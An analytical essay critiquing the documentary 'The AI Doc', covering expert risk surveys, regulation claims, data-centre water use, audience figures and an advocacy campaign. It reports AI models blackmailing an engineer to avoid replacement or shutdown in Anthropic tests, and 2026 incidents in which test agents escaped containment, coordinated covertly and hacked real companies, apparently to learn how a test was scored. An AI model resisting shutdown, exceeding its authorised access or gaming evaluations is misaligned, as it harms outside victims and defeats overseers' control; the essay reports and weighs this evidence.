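False balance means presenting views as equally well supported when the evidence for them is unequal. A familiar example is a television debate that gives a climate scientist and a climate change denier ten minutes each.

In Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt objects that the film treats Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, as the counterpart of Yudkowsky, whom she describes as an author of Harry Potter fan fiction. Her better argument, which draws on the newsletter writer David William Silva, is that extinction caused by software is an extraordinary claim, that the people who make it lack extraordinary evidence, and that Roher reacts with terror instead of asking them for some. These people also speak first, before viewers have anything to compare them with.

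She thinks viewers should know what these guests have proposed elsewhere. Yudkowsky has written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and Leahy has called for a 20-year pause in AI development. This is fair, because anyone Leahy persuades should know what he wants governments to do. But her summary omits that Yudkowsky proposed airstrikes as a way to enforce an international moratorium, which is more drastic than most arms control but is a recognisable form of it.

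Credentials don't settle the matter in her favour either. Bengio, who also appears in the film, has a Turing Award and takes the risk of extinction seriously. Opinion among researchers is much more divided than it is about climate change. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, was 5%. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. These figures could be too high, because most of the people invited didn't reply and those who were worried may have been more likely to. Even so, they show that taking the possibility seriously doesn't by itself make a film guilty of false balance.

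The film does misrepresent expert opinion in another way. Harris's remark about children not reaching high school implies a risk above 50%, more than ten times the survey's median, even though the survey's main question set no deadline. The optimists hardly discuss the risk. A researcher who puts the risk at 5% and considers that far too high would be close to the middle of her profession but would fit neither camp.

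The Bulwark's *How to Be Optimistic About the AI Apocalypse* defends the film's swings between terror and hope as true to the times. The swings may well reflect the public argument, in which the most confident people are the loudest. Muldowney and Bender suspect that Roher took most of his experts from *Time* magazine's 2023 list of the 100 most influential people in AI. Such a list identifies influential people reasonably well but is a poor guide to how many experts hold each view.

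Mowshowitz, who is very worried about extinction, unintentionally gives Weiss-Blatt some support. He writes that the optimists argue almost entirely that technology will turn out well because it has before, and he concludes that nobody has a good argument for not worrying at all. But he also reports that the economist Robin Hanson thinks there are better arguments for a low risk than those in the film, and he accepts that there are good arguments for a lower risk than Yudkowsky's institute estimates. The film gave viewers the worried camp's main arguments but very little of the best case against them.

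The film also leaves gaps in the case for worry. Mowshowitz can't remember hearing the word "alignment", the usual name for the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Speakers say unrestricted AI would lead to disaster mainly through misuse. Mowshowitz thinks AI systems would end up in charge even without misuse, because people would have to rely on them to compete with one another. He also wanted more on whether China might join a treaty.

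Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published its own answers to questions raised by the film. MIRI holds that AI will kill everyone if companies keep building it, that current safety techniques won't prevent this, and that governments need a treaty. A viewer who agrees could reasonably find "apocaloptimism" evasive. Even so, Rob Bensinger of MIRI recommended the film, and Verdon, from the opposite camp, called it pretty balanced. Praise from both camps is good evidence that Roher let each present its own views, but it is not evidence that their claims are true, and each claim has to be checked separately.

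### "It learned to do that on its own"

The blackmail story is the film's main experimental evidence. Roher asks whether anyone taught the AI system to blackmail an employee. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, replies, "No, it learned to do that on its own." At least one reviewer accepted this without question. Tallerico (2026), in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, mentions the AI "that decided to blackmail to keep itself alive" without saying that the company and its staff were fictional.

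Anthropic published two accounts of these tests in 2025. The first, in May, was part of its safety report on Claude Opus 4. The model played an assistant at an invented company and had access to company emails, from which it could infer that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing its values, the model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs. Anthropic explained that it had deliberately left the model only two options, to blackmail him or to accept its replacement. When the model had other options, it preferred to plead with the people in charge.

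The second report, *Agentic Misalignment*, came out in June and covered 16 models from several companies. In its main blackmail test, an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Telling models not to do such things reduced the rate, but not to zero.

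Weiss-Blatt objects that the researchers worked through hundreds of prompts until blackmail became the usual result. The published rate of 96% therefore describes one carefully chosen situation. If, to use invented numbers, they had tried 300 versions of the story, and one produced blackmail 96% of the time while the other 299 produced none, the average over all versions would be about 0.3%. Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

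But she goes too far in calling the story debunked. The researchers hadn't trained the model to blackmail anyone or told it to, so Ladish's answer to the literal question was correct. Other companies' models behaved the same way, so the result is probably not just a quirk of one model. Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed far more often when it stated that the situation was real (55%) than when it stated that it was in a test (6.5%). This is at most suggestive evidence that it wasn't just playing along with an obvious drama, because a model's statements about its situation aren't a reliable guide to what causes its behaviour.

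The scene would have been accurate if Ladish had added one sentence explaining that researchers had built a situation in which blackmail was the model's only way to save itself.

### Sandwiches and AI

Leahy tells Roher that there is "more regulation on selling a sandwich to the public" than on developing AI. Techdirt calls this false and lists the kinds of law that already apply to AI, including consumer protection, competition, employment, civil rights and contract law. Weiss-Blatt also quotes Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said that existing laws cover AI.

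The list is weaker than it looks because nearly everything on it also applies to sandwich shops, which must obey employment law and must not deceive their customers. Comparing the two trades requires looking at the rules specific to each, and AI had several by March 2026.

| Law | Main requirements | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned uses | Bans certain uses, such as social scoring | In force since February 2025 |
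| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Makers document their models; makers of the most powerful ones also assess and reduce serious risks | In force since August 2025, with fines available from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties for large developers | Signed in December 2025, in force from January 2027 |
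| US Take It Down Act | Bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI fakes; platforms must remove them | Ban since May 2025, removal duty since May 2026 |

As a claim about how much regulation existed, Leahy's line was wrong when the film opened. It may have been more accurate when he said it, since filming began well before most of these laws took effect, but the film-makers kept it in.

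He could fairly have said that American AI companies need less government permission than sandwich shops do. A sandwich shop generally needs a permit from the local health department before it can open, and an inspector usually visits first. In March 2026 no American law required a company to get a licence or pass a government inspection before training or releasing a powerful model. California's law makes a company publish its safety plan, but officials don't have to approve it. People who want AI companies to ask permission first have a real complaint, and the slogan makes it easy to dismiss.

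The claim that AI is less regulated than sandwiches has nonetheless remained in use since the film's release. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute repeated it in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into other companies' systems. Leahy now wants much stricter rules than those for sandwich shops, and told Democracy Now! that governments should make it a crime to create superintelligence, as they do with building a nuclear bomb.

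### Data centres and drinking water

The third disputed claim, about a present harm, is Karen Hao's statement in the film that people near data centres are "literally at risk, potentially of running out of drinking water". Weiss-Blatt replies that Hao had to correct a water figure in her book *Empire of AI* that was too high by a factor of 4,500.

The figure concerned a data centre that Google had planned near Santiago, Chile. Hao originally wrote that it could use about 1,000 times as much water as the population of the surrounding municipality. Much of the error came from confusing litres with cubic metres in the local figures she relied on. After correction for the 4,500-fold error, the estimate falls to about 22% of the residents' water use. The correction is humiliating, but that is still a lot of water for one building in a country with a long drought.

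Techdirt cites a Washington Post report on measured water use in Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix. Data centres there used about 905 million gallons in a year, or 0.1% of all the water used in the county, while golf courses used 29 billion gallons. At a typical American household rate of about 80 gallons per person per day, 905 million gallons would supply roughly 31,000 of the county's more than four million people.

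However, county averages can hide a heavy local burden. In the small city of The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021, according to records that the city released after a dispute with The Oregonian. Weiss-Blatt also writes that most of the water used by data centres returns to its source unchanged. This may not be true of a given site, because many data centres cool their machines by evaporating water, which then doesn't return to the local supply.

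The closest case to Hao's warning may be in Georgia. In 2025 The New York Times reported on a couple whose well began to fail after Meta started building a data centre nearby. Meta denied responsibility. If the couple were right, the likely cause was construction, so the case would be a poor example of data centres using up a town's water. Hao did say "potentially", and a few places may face serious shortages that data centres make worse. Unless the film explains those limits, viewers will probably imagine a much wider danger than the measurements support.

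### Present harms and screen time

Critics who wanted more about present harms usually assume that these harms are easier to prove than forecasts. The water dispute shows that figures about present harms still need checking. But many of the harms these critics mention are well documented, and the film gives them little time. Tallerico liked the film but thought it spent too little time on apps that "nudify" people and chatbots that tell users how to kill themselves. Pulliam-Moore says the film rushes past the underpaid workers who prepare data for AI companies. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* describes wanting to hear more from Timnit Gebru, who appears only briefly.

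Several critics say the film leaves out the more basic question of who would benefit from AI. Tallerico asks who would get the personal tutors and doctors that the optimists promise, since rich people tend to get new technology first. TheWrap points out that a society in which nobody has to work can't function if people still need wages to pay for things, and that health insurers will still charge customers who have lost their jobs to AI. In both cases, someone in the film describes the benefit at length and isn't asked who will own the machines.

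The film's oddest omission is the threat AI poses to film-makers. According to Muldowney and Bender, Roher tells Altman that the project began when he tried an image generator that left him both terrified and impressed. Yet TheWrap found that the film, which premiered to an audience of film-makers, almost completely ignores what AI is doing to their industry.

A defender of the film can answer that the worst danger deserves the most time, since even a 5% chance of extinction would be worse than most things on the critics' list. Mowshowitz thinks the film was right to concentrate on deepfakes, inequality and jobs among the lesser dangers, and to pass quickly over those he considers exaggerated. These arguments support giving extinction a large share of the film, but they don't justify choosing alarming predictions over checkable facts when explaining how AI companies behave now.

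In *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, the journalist Brian Merchant (2026) rejects the idea that AI will exterminate humanity, but thinks the fear of it may strengthen the movement against big technology companies. He was responding to a week in which people who rarely talked about AI kept asking him whether it would kill them. If he is right, fear of extinction could draw people towards the present harms he cares about. Surveys and experiments would be needed to show whether those people went on to care about data workers or deepfakes. The critics are right that Roher cut short the film's treatment of present harms, which is much easier to establish.

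### Half a million dollars and two trillion

Weiss-Blatt also disputes the film's portrayal of Harris as a mediator between extremes. Techdirt reports that his Center for Humane Technology received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute for AI policy work and "messaging cohesion within the AI X-risk" community, meaning people who campaign on existential risk. The figure comes from a hostile critic, but it is specific, and either organisation could easily correct it if it were wrong.

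If she is right, Roher should have told viewers. A group that takes money to help one camp agree on its message can still be correct, but viewers shouldn't mistake its co-founder for a neutral judge. The grant is weak evidence that Harris says what donors pay him to say, because foundations usually fund people who already agree with them. Whether or not he gets a share of the profits, his organisation also benefits when he appears in a successful film, as it acknowledged after *The Social Dilemma*.

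Weiss-Blatt overreaches when she says that Harris has argued against using AI to help with cancer. She quotes him saying in 2023 that he wouldn't accept a cure for his late mother if the world went extinct a year later as a result. Almost anyone would refuse that trade, and the quotation doesn't help settle the actual disagreement, which is whether the world faces one like it. Weiss-Blatt also has a position to defend, since she writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*.

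The executives have far more money at stake. TheWrap complains that Roher never really engages with their "gigantic conflict of interest". Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a value of $2 trillion, according to *I Just Saw the Forbidden Sam Altman Movie* (Strange, 2026). At that value, a 0.1% stake would be worth $2 billion, or 4,000 times the reported grant to Harris's organisation. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he held no shares in OpenAI, so his interest was less direct, though his influence depended on the company's success.

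TheWrap assumes that this money makes executives sound hopeful, but other critics agree with the Tremper interviewees who called talk of danger hype. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) treats insiders' warnings of extinction as a demand for investment. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* calls the threat of extinction a story imposed by the industry. Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* reports that members of a university panel agreed after a screening that the film amplifies this hype.

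The AI industry didn't invent the fear of AI, though that fear may well be good for business. In 2000, Yudkowsky co-founded the organisation that became MIRI, 15 years before OpenAI existed. The theory that companies use fear to sell their products also doesn't easily explain Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Merchant reports Coxon's claim that almost everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic believes there is a decent chance that their systems could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. According to NDTV, Coxon left before his shares in the company had vested, so he gave up money to say this, though he could still be mistaken.

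An executive's shares in his company give viewers a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on his word. But if both hope and fear can raise the company's value, viewers can't tell which of his statements to doubt just from knowing that he owns shares.

### The incidents of 2026

Some evidence of that kind arrived four months after the film opened. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, when the agents broke out of the test and into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test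 was scored.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

The incidents badly weaken one objection to the film's warnings, that AI systems misbehave only in scenarios written to make them misbehave. The victims were real, and nobody had designed the tests to make agents attack outsiders. But the agents at OpenAI were in a hacking test, so they had been told to break into something. They attacked the wrong targets by means nobody had approved. This is different from an office assistant that starts committing crimes, and neither company permanently lost control of its systems.

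David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Democracy Now! that such incidents are "what we should expect" from the way companies build AI, because they understand it so poorly. But Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says in PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026) that focusing on machines going rogue distracts from the real problem.

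How far the incidents should change anyone's estimate of extinction depends on how much more likely they were if AI is heading for catastrophe than if it isn't. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

**new odds = old odds × (chance of the incidents if catastrophe is coming ÷ chance of them if it is not)**

If the incidents were twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, someone who had put the risk at 5%, the median in the 2023 survey, would raise it to about 9.5% (odds of 5 to 95 become 10 to 95). Someone who had put it at 60% would raise it to 75%. The factor of two is invented, and it could easily be smaller, because badly secured tests would also produce break-ins in a world where AI never threatens humanity. On any plausible figure, the incidents are a good reason to worry more about controlling AI agents, but they don't justify telling a father that his child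 may not reach high school.

Weiss-Blatt's objection to the confidence of the forecasts therefore still holds, though her dismissal of the experimental evidence looks weaker than it did in March. The complaint that the interviews were too gentle looks stronger. Altman told Roher that OpenAI would make its systems safe by releasing them gradually and testing them, but in July the danger came from a test. Roher couldn't have known this, but he could have asked what would stop a dangerous system from escaping while OpenAI was testing it.

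The incidents also make it harder to separate speculative dangers from present harms. Hugging Face was actually attacked by software that its makers had failed to contain, so people who campaign against present harms now have as much reason to study that failure as people who fear extinction. But the attack does not make up for how little time the film gives to workers and victims of deepfakes.

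## Who saw The AI Doc

Few people saw *The AI Doc* in cinemas. It opened in 786 cinemas on 27 March 2026 and took $646,020 in its first weekend, according to the box-office tracking website The Numbers. Takings fell 61% the next weekend. The total after two weeks was $1,271,825, the latest figure the site lists.

Dividing that total by an average ticket price gives a rough size for the audience:

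**$1,271,825 ÷ $12 per ticket ≈ 106,000 tickets**

The $12 average ticket price is an assumption. The film would have sold about 127,000 tickets at $10 each, or about 85,000 at $15. The true average may be a little under $12, because revenue rose on both Tuesdays, when many cinemas sell cheaper tickets. The film trade normally counts Canada as part of the domestic market, so 106,000 tickets is about one for every 3,600 people in the United States and Canada.

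The average cinema took $822 over the opening weekend, or about 68 tickets in three days. If each cinema showed the film four times a day, which is another assumption, about six people attended each showing. Shira, in *The AI Doc is in theaters now*, counted three people in the room, including Shira and a companion. On Monday 6 April the average cinema took $26, enough for two tickets. Some showings in big cities were surely much fuller. Kwan hoped that strangers would start talking when the credits rolled, but many showings may have had too few people for that.

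The film earned just over half of its takings in the first three days. Films that open widely usually earn a lot early because the keenest people go first, but takings tend to fall more slowly than this when viewers urge a film on their friends. On Saturday 4 April, the film took an unusually high $138,220, more than on the Friday and Sunday around it combined. Groups going together or the Easter weekend could have caused this, but the takings alone aren't enough to establish the cause.

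### Compared with *An Inconvenient Truth*

*An Inconvenient Truth*, the film Harris hopes to match, took about $24 million in American cinemas in 2006, when an average ticket cost about $6.55. That makes about 3.7 million tickets, roughly 35 times as many as *The AI Doc* sold. The gap in dollars is smaller, 19 to 1, because tickets now cost more. Gore's film opened in four cinemas and played in just under 600 at its widest, fewer than *The AI Doc* had on its first day.

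The comparison is harsh in one respect, because anyone mildly curious about *The AI Doc* could rent it at home 18 days after it opened, whereas Gore's audience waited about six months for the DVD. People had also become used to watching documentaries at home. Brett Ratner, who directed *Melania*, a film about Melania Trump, said at its premiere, "You can't expect a documentary to play in theaters." The film nevertheless opened at about $7 million at the end of January 2026, nearly eleven times what *The AI Doc* took in its first weekend. Fortune (2026) reports that this was the best opening in 14 years for any documentary that wasn't a concert film.

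So the small cinema audience is poor evidence that people had no interest in AI. It does mean that *The AI Doc* can reach a mass audience only through home viewing.

### From cinemas to Netflix

| Where people could watch | From (2026) | Size of the audience |
|---|---|---|
| Cinemas | 27 March | About 106,000 tickets, at an assumed $12 |
| Paid rental or download | 14 April | Unknown |
| Peacock, a subscription service | 15 May | Unknown |
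| Blu-ray | 19 May | Unknown |
| Netflix | 15 September | At most about 4.7 million views in the first 13 days |

The rental and Peacock dates come from When To Stream's *THE AI DOC Gets Peacock Streaming Premiere Date* (2026), and the Blu-ray date from Universal Pictures. No audience figures for these releases seem to be public, although The Numbers sells estimates of home-video revenue. The film also had limited cinema releases in New Zealand, Uruguay and Australia, but The Numbers gives no takings for them.

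*The AI Doc* came to Netflix under a standing agreement, so its arrival there is not evidence that it had found an audience. Moore (2026), in *Sundance Documentary ‘The AI Doc’ Sets September Netflix Release*, explains that films from Universal and Focus Features typically spend four months on Peacock, then ten on Netflix, then return to Peacock. The agreement gives the film until about July 2027 to find viewers on Netflix in the United States.

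When the film was released for streaming, CHT announced in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) that "Hundreds of millions of people can now see" it. This is plausible as a statement about availability. Netflix has well over 300 million subscribers, according to ScreenCrush (2026), and the film was also available outside the United States. Antena 3's *Un documentar nou pe Netflix arată „care-i faza” cu AI-ul* (2026) reports that it reached Netflix in Romania on the same day. But an Australian reader without Netflix replied to CHT within minutes that she couldn't find the film on Amazon Prime and that the YouTube link didn't work in her country.

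But CHT was counting how many people could watch the film, not how many had watched it. Later publicity could confuse the two, as the website for *The Social Dilemma* did when it described 38 million households as 38 million viewers.

### What the Netflix charts rule out

Netflix publishes a weekly list of its ten most viewed English-language films worldwide. The Futon Critic's *Netflix Top 10* (2026) gives the list for 14 to 20 September, which covers the film's first six days on the service. *The AI Doc* isn't on that list, where *Shrek* came tenth with 2.2 million views. It also isn't on The Futon Critic's list for the following week, where *Top Gun: Maverick* came tenth with 2.5 million. A film that misses the list can't have had more views than the one in tenth place, so *The AI Doc* had at most 4.7 million views over the two weeks, which is the figure in the table.

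Netflix calculates a view like this:

**views = total hours watched ÷ running time in hours**

Four households that each stopped watching *The AI Doc* after 26 of its 104 minutes would together count as one view, as would a family of four who watched the whole film together. The number of people who saw at least part of the film could therefore be higher than the number of views. Netflix's figures are the only ones available, and ScreenCrush points out that nobody outside the company can check them. They also can't be compared directly with those for *The Social Dilemma*, which Netflix counted differently.

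A ceiling of 4.7 million is very loose, because the charts would look the same whether the film had two million views in its first week or twenty thousand. Still, even a twentieth of the first week's ceiling would equal the entire cinema audience. Netflix also ranks films by country, so *The AI Doc* may have made the American list, but those lists give positions without numbers of views.

The charts do rule out a hit on the scale that CHT's announcement might suggest. Competition wasn't unusually strong, since Netflix's film viewing had just reached its low point for the year (McNulty, *NETFLIX Hits '26 Film Low Point*, 2026). *Most Watched Documentaries on Netflix in 2026 So Far* (What's on Netflix, 2026) ranks *Kidnapped: Elizabeth Smart* third, with 35.5 million views. That film had months to collect them, so the gap would be smaller over the same number of days. It is also about a notorious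 crime, as are the documentaries directly above and below it on the list. It is harder to attract casual viewers to a film in which experts struggle to define AI.

Netflix's half-yearly viewing report may provide an actual viewing figure for *The AI Doc*. The report for January to June came out on 16 July (Lee, 2026, *10 Most-Watched Netflix Movies in the First Half of 2026*), two months before the film joined the service. The next report should cover the film's first three and a half months there.

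### Lecture halls and group outings

Some people saw the film at university screenings. After the NYU Tisch preview in March, Dartmouth College's Neukom Institute for Computational Science hosted a screening on 28 May. The institute's director, Daniel Rockmore, had already seen the film and thought it would start a good discussion. Dartmouth describes the event as "well-attended" but gives no attendance figure.

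Rockmore asked the audience to watch critically, and his panel did, accusing the film of amplifying hype. When a student asked what new graduates could do about a job market shaped by AI, Roopika Risam, who chairs Film and Media Studies, urged them to build relationships with other people. That may be excellent advice, but it differs from the film's, which is to write to one's congressperson. A campaign's count of hosted screenings can include events like this one, because the host chooses the panel and the panel may spend the evening arguing with the film.

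In Toronto, the AI Collective, a network that claims more than 200,000 members, joined other local groups for an outing to a commercial cinema. It invited pessimists, optimists and sceptics, and said it was working with communities across the United States and Canada to arrange more discussions. The Toronto attendees bought their own tickets from the cinema, so the box-office total probably already includes them.

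The film also came up at a Vatican-sponsored event in Rome in May, according to a single comment under CHT's Netflix announcement. Sister Rose Pacatte wrote that she had heard Harris and others speak "on AI and this doc" at the Pontifical Urban University, but she didn't mention a screening.

There is no total for organised screenings. A hypothetical hundred screenings with 200 people each would add 20,000 viewers, which is useful next to the cinema audience but tiny by Netflix's standards. Their value to a campaign depends more on who comes than on how many, and a private showing for a dozen legislators wouldn't show up in any of the figures above.

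### Who these people were

People who saw *The AI Doc* in March had to hear of it, find a cinema showing it, and pay, so the audience was strongly self-selected. Several of the viewers who praised it early were already closely involved in the debate about AI. Besides Bensinger and Verdon, Mowshowitz names the economist Tyler Cowen, who writes often about AI, and Riley Goodside, known for his work on prompting language models. But people who write about AI for a living are the easiest viewers to find online, so a list of them can't show what share of the audience they made up.

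Netflix makes it much easier for people with little interest in AI to come across the film. Upworthy's *'The AI Doc' documentary on Netflix is horrifying, hopeful, and beautifully human* begins with its writer scrolling past technology documentaries in search of a Jane Austen adaptation. She had been avoiding the subject of AI, but she noticed a picture with the words "What is AI?", watched the experts hesitate, and stayed for the whole film. She is the kind of viewer a campaign wants, but she is only one person, and she had a reason to be curious, since she jokes nervously that AI threatens her job as a writer.

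Audience ratings don't show how typical she is. In early June, Rotten Tomatoes gave the film an audience score of 87%, based on "100+" ratings from verified ticket buyers. That is probably no more than a few ratings for every thousand tickets, from people who felt strongly enough to leave one. The score suggests that those people liked the film, but it doesn't show how old they were, how they vote or what they thought about AI beforehand.

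There seems to be no public survey of the audience on those points. The campus screenings presumably drew students and academics, who are younger or better educated than most Americans, but they were a small part of the audience. The audience's politics matter especially because Kwan wanted a film that wouldn't split left from right. He may have succeeded, but it would be hard to tell if nearly everyone who bought a ticket votes the same way.

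Prior concern matters most for judging the film's effect. Howell found that 82% of viewers of *The Age of Stupid* were already very concerned about climate change. If the same proportion of *The AI Doc*'s cinema audience was already very concerned about AI, about 87,000 of the 106,000 tickets went to those people and only about 19,000 to anyone else. If 500,000 people watch the film on Netflix and half of them were already very concerned, streaming would add 250,000 less worried viewers, about 13 times as many as the cinemas supplied. Both proportions are guesses for this film and the Netflix audience is hypothetical, but streaming could bring in far more new people than the cinema release did without the film ever entering Netflix's top ten.

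## The campaign attached to The AI Doc

Viewers who want to act after seeing *The AI Doc* can go to the website The AI Doc Get Involved or to a page on CHT's site. The CHT page offers the policy report *The AI Roadmap* and membership in what CHT calls the Human Movement. CHT has also written a discussion guide for the film.

The QR code at the end of the film probably leads to Get Involved, since the distributor, Universal Pictures, recommends that site on its *AI Doc* page for "ways to join the apocaloptimist community". Center for Humane Technology's *"The AI Doc" Opens Friday*, a message to supporters in the week of release, recommends the site for buying tickets. Shapira linked to it from his interview with Harris and Tremper and urged listeners to demand a seat at the table. None of the three names the organisation that runs the site or explains what happens to the details people leave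 there.

Whoever runs the campaign decides what viewers hear after the film. A distributor would probably use a mailing list to sell films, while an advocacy group could ask the same people a year later to call their senators.

### The producers' other organisation

The Creators Coalition on AI (CCAI), a Hollywood group, is an obvious candidate, though the evidence is circumstantial. Tremper is its interim executive director, and his interview with Shapira spends about five minutes on taking action through the site. Kwan and Wang, his fellow producers, founded CCAI with the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and others. In HitRecord's *Announcing the Creators' Coalition on AI*, Gordon-Levitt credits Kwan with the idea and mentions his forthcoming documentary. The news aggregator Particle News also lists Randima Fernando, a co-founder of CHT, among CCAI's early leaders. The film, CHT and CCAI therefore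 share several people, regardless of which organization holds the mailing list.

CCAI launched in late 2025 with 18 founders and more than 500 signatories, according to PetaPixel's *Creators Coalition Will Face Down the Threat From Generative AI* (2026). The Decoder's *Oscar winners and Hollywood A-listers launch coalition to set AI rules* lists the coalition's four main issues as consent and fair pay for creative work used to train AI models, protecting jobs, preventing deepfakes, and keeping a place for human creativity. The list doesn't include human extinction. PetaPixel quotes Gordon-Levitt as saying the threat comes from AI companies' "unethical business practices", not from the technology.

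The film includes almost nothing about AI's effect on film-makers, as TheWrap complained, and CCAI was already working on that issue. There is a good case for keeping that work separate from the film. Camera operators come to meetings because they are worried about their jobs, but a general audience might lose patience with directors worrying about theirs. However, a viewer who signed up because Yudkowsky had frightened her could be puzzled to receive news about training data.

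CCAI's founders spent more than six months before the launch talking to Hollywood's unions, studios and agencies, according to downthetubes' *Creators Coalition on AI gathers steam*. The group was still active in June 2026, when Tremper presented the first of its planned quarterly updates in Sundance Collab's *Exploring AI with the Creators Coalition on AI (CCAI)* (2026). CCAI had hundreds of supporters before the film opened, so its survival doesn't show that the film recruited anyone.

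### Seven principles

CHT's Roadmap sets out seven principles and proposes changes to laws, product design and norms, meaning shared beliefs about what is acceptable. Pete Furlong, an analyst at CHT, argues that these changes reinforce one another. If people think of a chatbot as a product, like a car, they will want a law that makes its manufacturer liable. The law gives the manufacturer a reason to improve the design, and people who get used to safer designs expect more of the next product.

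The table draws on two Center for Humane Technology sources, the website summary *The AI Roadmap* and the podcast *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*. The podcast's policy discussion covers only the first four principles in the table. The full report goes into more detail on all seven.

| Principle | Main proposals | Laws or bills CHT mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Build AI safely and transparently | Safety tests before release, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers | A whistleblower bill from Senator Chuck Grassley; laws in New York, California and Colorado |
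| Companies owe the public a duty of care | Treat AI as a product, so that its maker is liable for harm | The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress |
| Design for human well-being | No legal personhood for AI, chatbots that don't imitate people, extra protection for children | Bills on chatbot design in California, Oregon and Utah |
| Don't automate away meaningful work | Taxes that favour employing people, apprenticeships, money from AI companies for displaced workers | Bills to study AI's effect on the economy |
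| Protect rights and freedom | Control over one's own data and likeness | State laws on sexual deepfakes |
| Agree international limits | Cooperation between governments to calm the AI race and secure safeguards | None |
| Balance power in society | A say for the public in how companies build AI and how governments control it | None |

Product liability is the best developed of these ideas. Someone hurt by a badly designed ladder can sue the manufacturer even if no regulator has written a rule about ladders. CHT wants the same for AI, so that the law also covers harms nobody has yet thought to ban. The AI LEAD Act, sponsored by Democrat Richard Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would define AI as a product. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027. Durbin is also retiring, so its supporters may soon need a new Democratic sponsor.

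CHT's main worry is that companies will claim their chatbots' words are protected speech. Character.AI made this argument in a lawsuit brought by the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who killed himself after forming an intense relationship with one of its chatbots. CHT worked on the case. Camille Carlton, CHT's policy director, says accepting the argument would be the start of legal personhood for AI, and that victims could end up suing a chatbot, which has no money, when they should be suing the company.

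That goes further than Character.AI's own argument, which relied on users' right to receive speech. Recognizing that right wouldn't make the chatbot a person. The argument could still protect the company from lawsuits, which is reason enough for CHT to oppose it. In May 2025 the judge declined, at that early stage, to accept that the chatbot's output was speech.

### From the film's warnings to the campaign's demands

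Roher gives most of the film to forecasts and hurries past many present harms, but the campaign's Roadmap is most specific about harms people have already suffered. It responds to teenage suicides with proposals on liability and on chatbots that pretend to be human, and it covers deepfakes and surveillance under rights. Its proposals on jobs are less specific, and Furlong admits that no single policy would change the incentives.

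The film's most memorable scenes are about extinction, but the seven principles and the website summary don't mention extinction or biological weapons. The closest phrase to extinction in the summary is "AI that operates beyond human control", which CHT says threatens to destabilise political, economic and social systems.

Liability would do little to prevent extinction directly. The threat of a lawsuit works when the victim survives to sue and the company can afford to pay, and neither would be true after the worst disasters. Liability might help indirectly, because a company that expects to pay for small failures has a reason to understand its systems better. But a company could become very careful about how its chatbot talks to teenagers and still take large risks with its most powerful model.

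Harris offers something closer on the podcast, where he names his proposed laws after films. The No HAL 9000 law, after the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would stop companies from putting AI into sensitive infrastructure unless they could verify that people can control it. This demand addresses loss of control, and a regulator could try to write it into a rule. But a law about where companies deploy AI wouldn't have applied when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI was testing them. CHT's demand for tests before release wouldn't cover this case either, unless it came with rules for containing the system during the test.

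The principles also leave out data centres, which Fox News's *'The AI Doc' Review* lists among the film's hot topics. This seems like a missed opportunity. A data centre needs land, power and usually some local permission, so opponents can often take their objections to a local council that can refuse it. Of all the film's subjects, data centres are the most like fracking, where local screenings of *Gasland* may have helped towns pass bans. Harris does suggest asking candidates about data centres, but the campaign page has no material for worried residents to use at planning meetings.

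### What it means to join the Human Movement

CHT's launch message told people to see the film, talk about it with the discussion guide, and then join the Human Movement to "turn individual action into collective power". On the podcast, Harris gave examples of what belongs to the movement, including turning a phone's screen grey, learning a language instead of scrolling at night, and employees threatening to resign over mass surveillance. Raskin added smiling at a baby on a plane.

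Such a broad definition makes the movement easy to join, and it may reassure people who feel that the problem is too big for them. Raskin says he wants to prevent "denial, despair, deflection". But if smiling at a baby counts, nobody can tell whether the movement is growing, and members who have done nothing about AI can feel they have done their share. The definition also allows CHT to claim successes that grew out of earlier work. In the week the film opened, juries in California and New Mexico found Meta and Google liable for addictive designs and for failing to protect children. CHT called the verdicts part of "the ongoing human movement". Raskin had testified at one of the trials, but the lawsuits were filed years before the campaign began.

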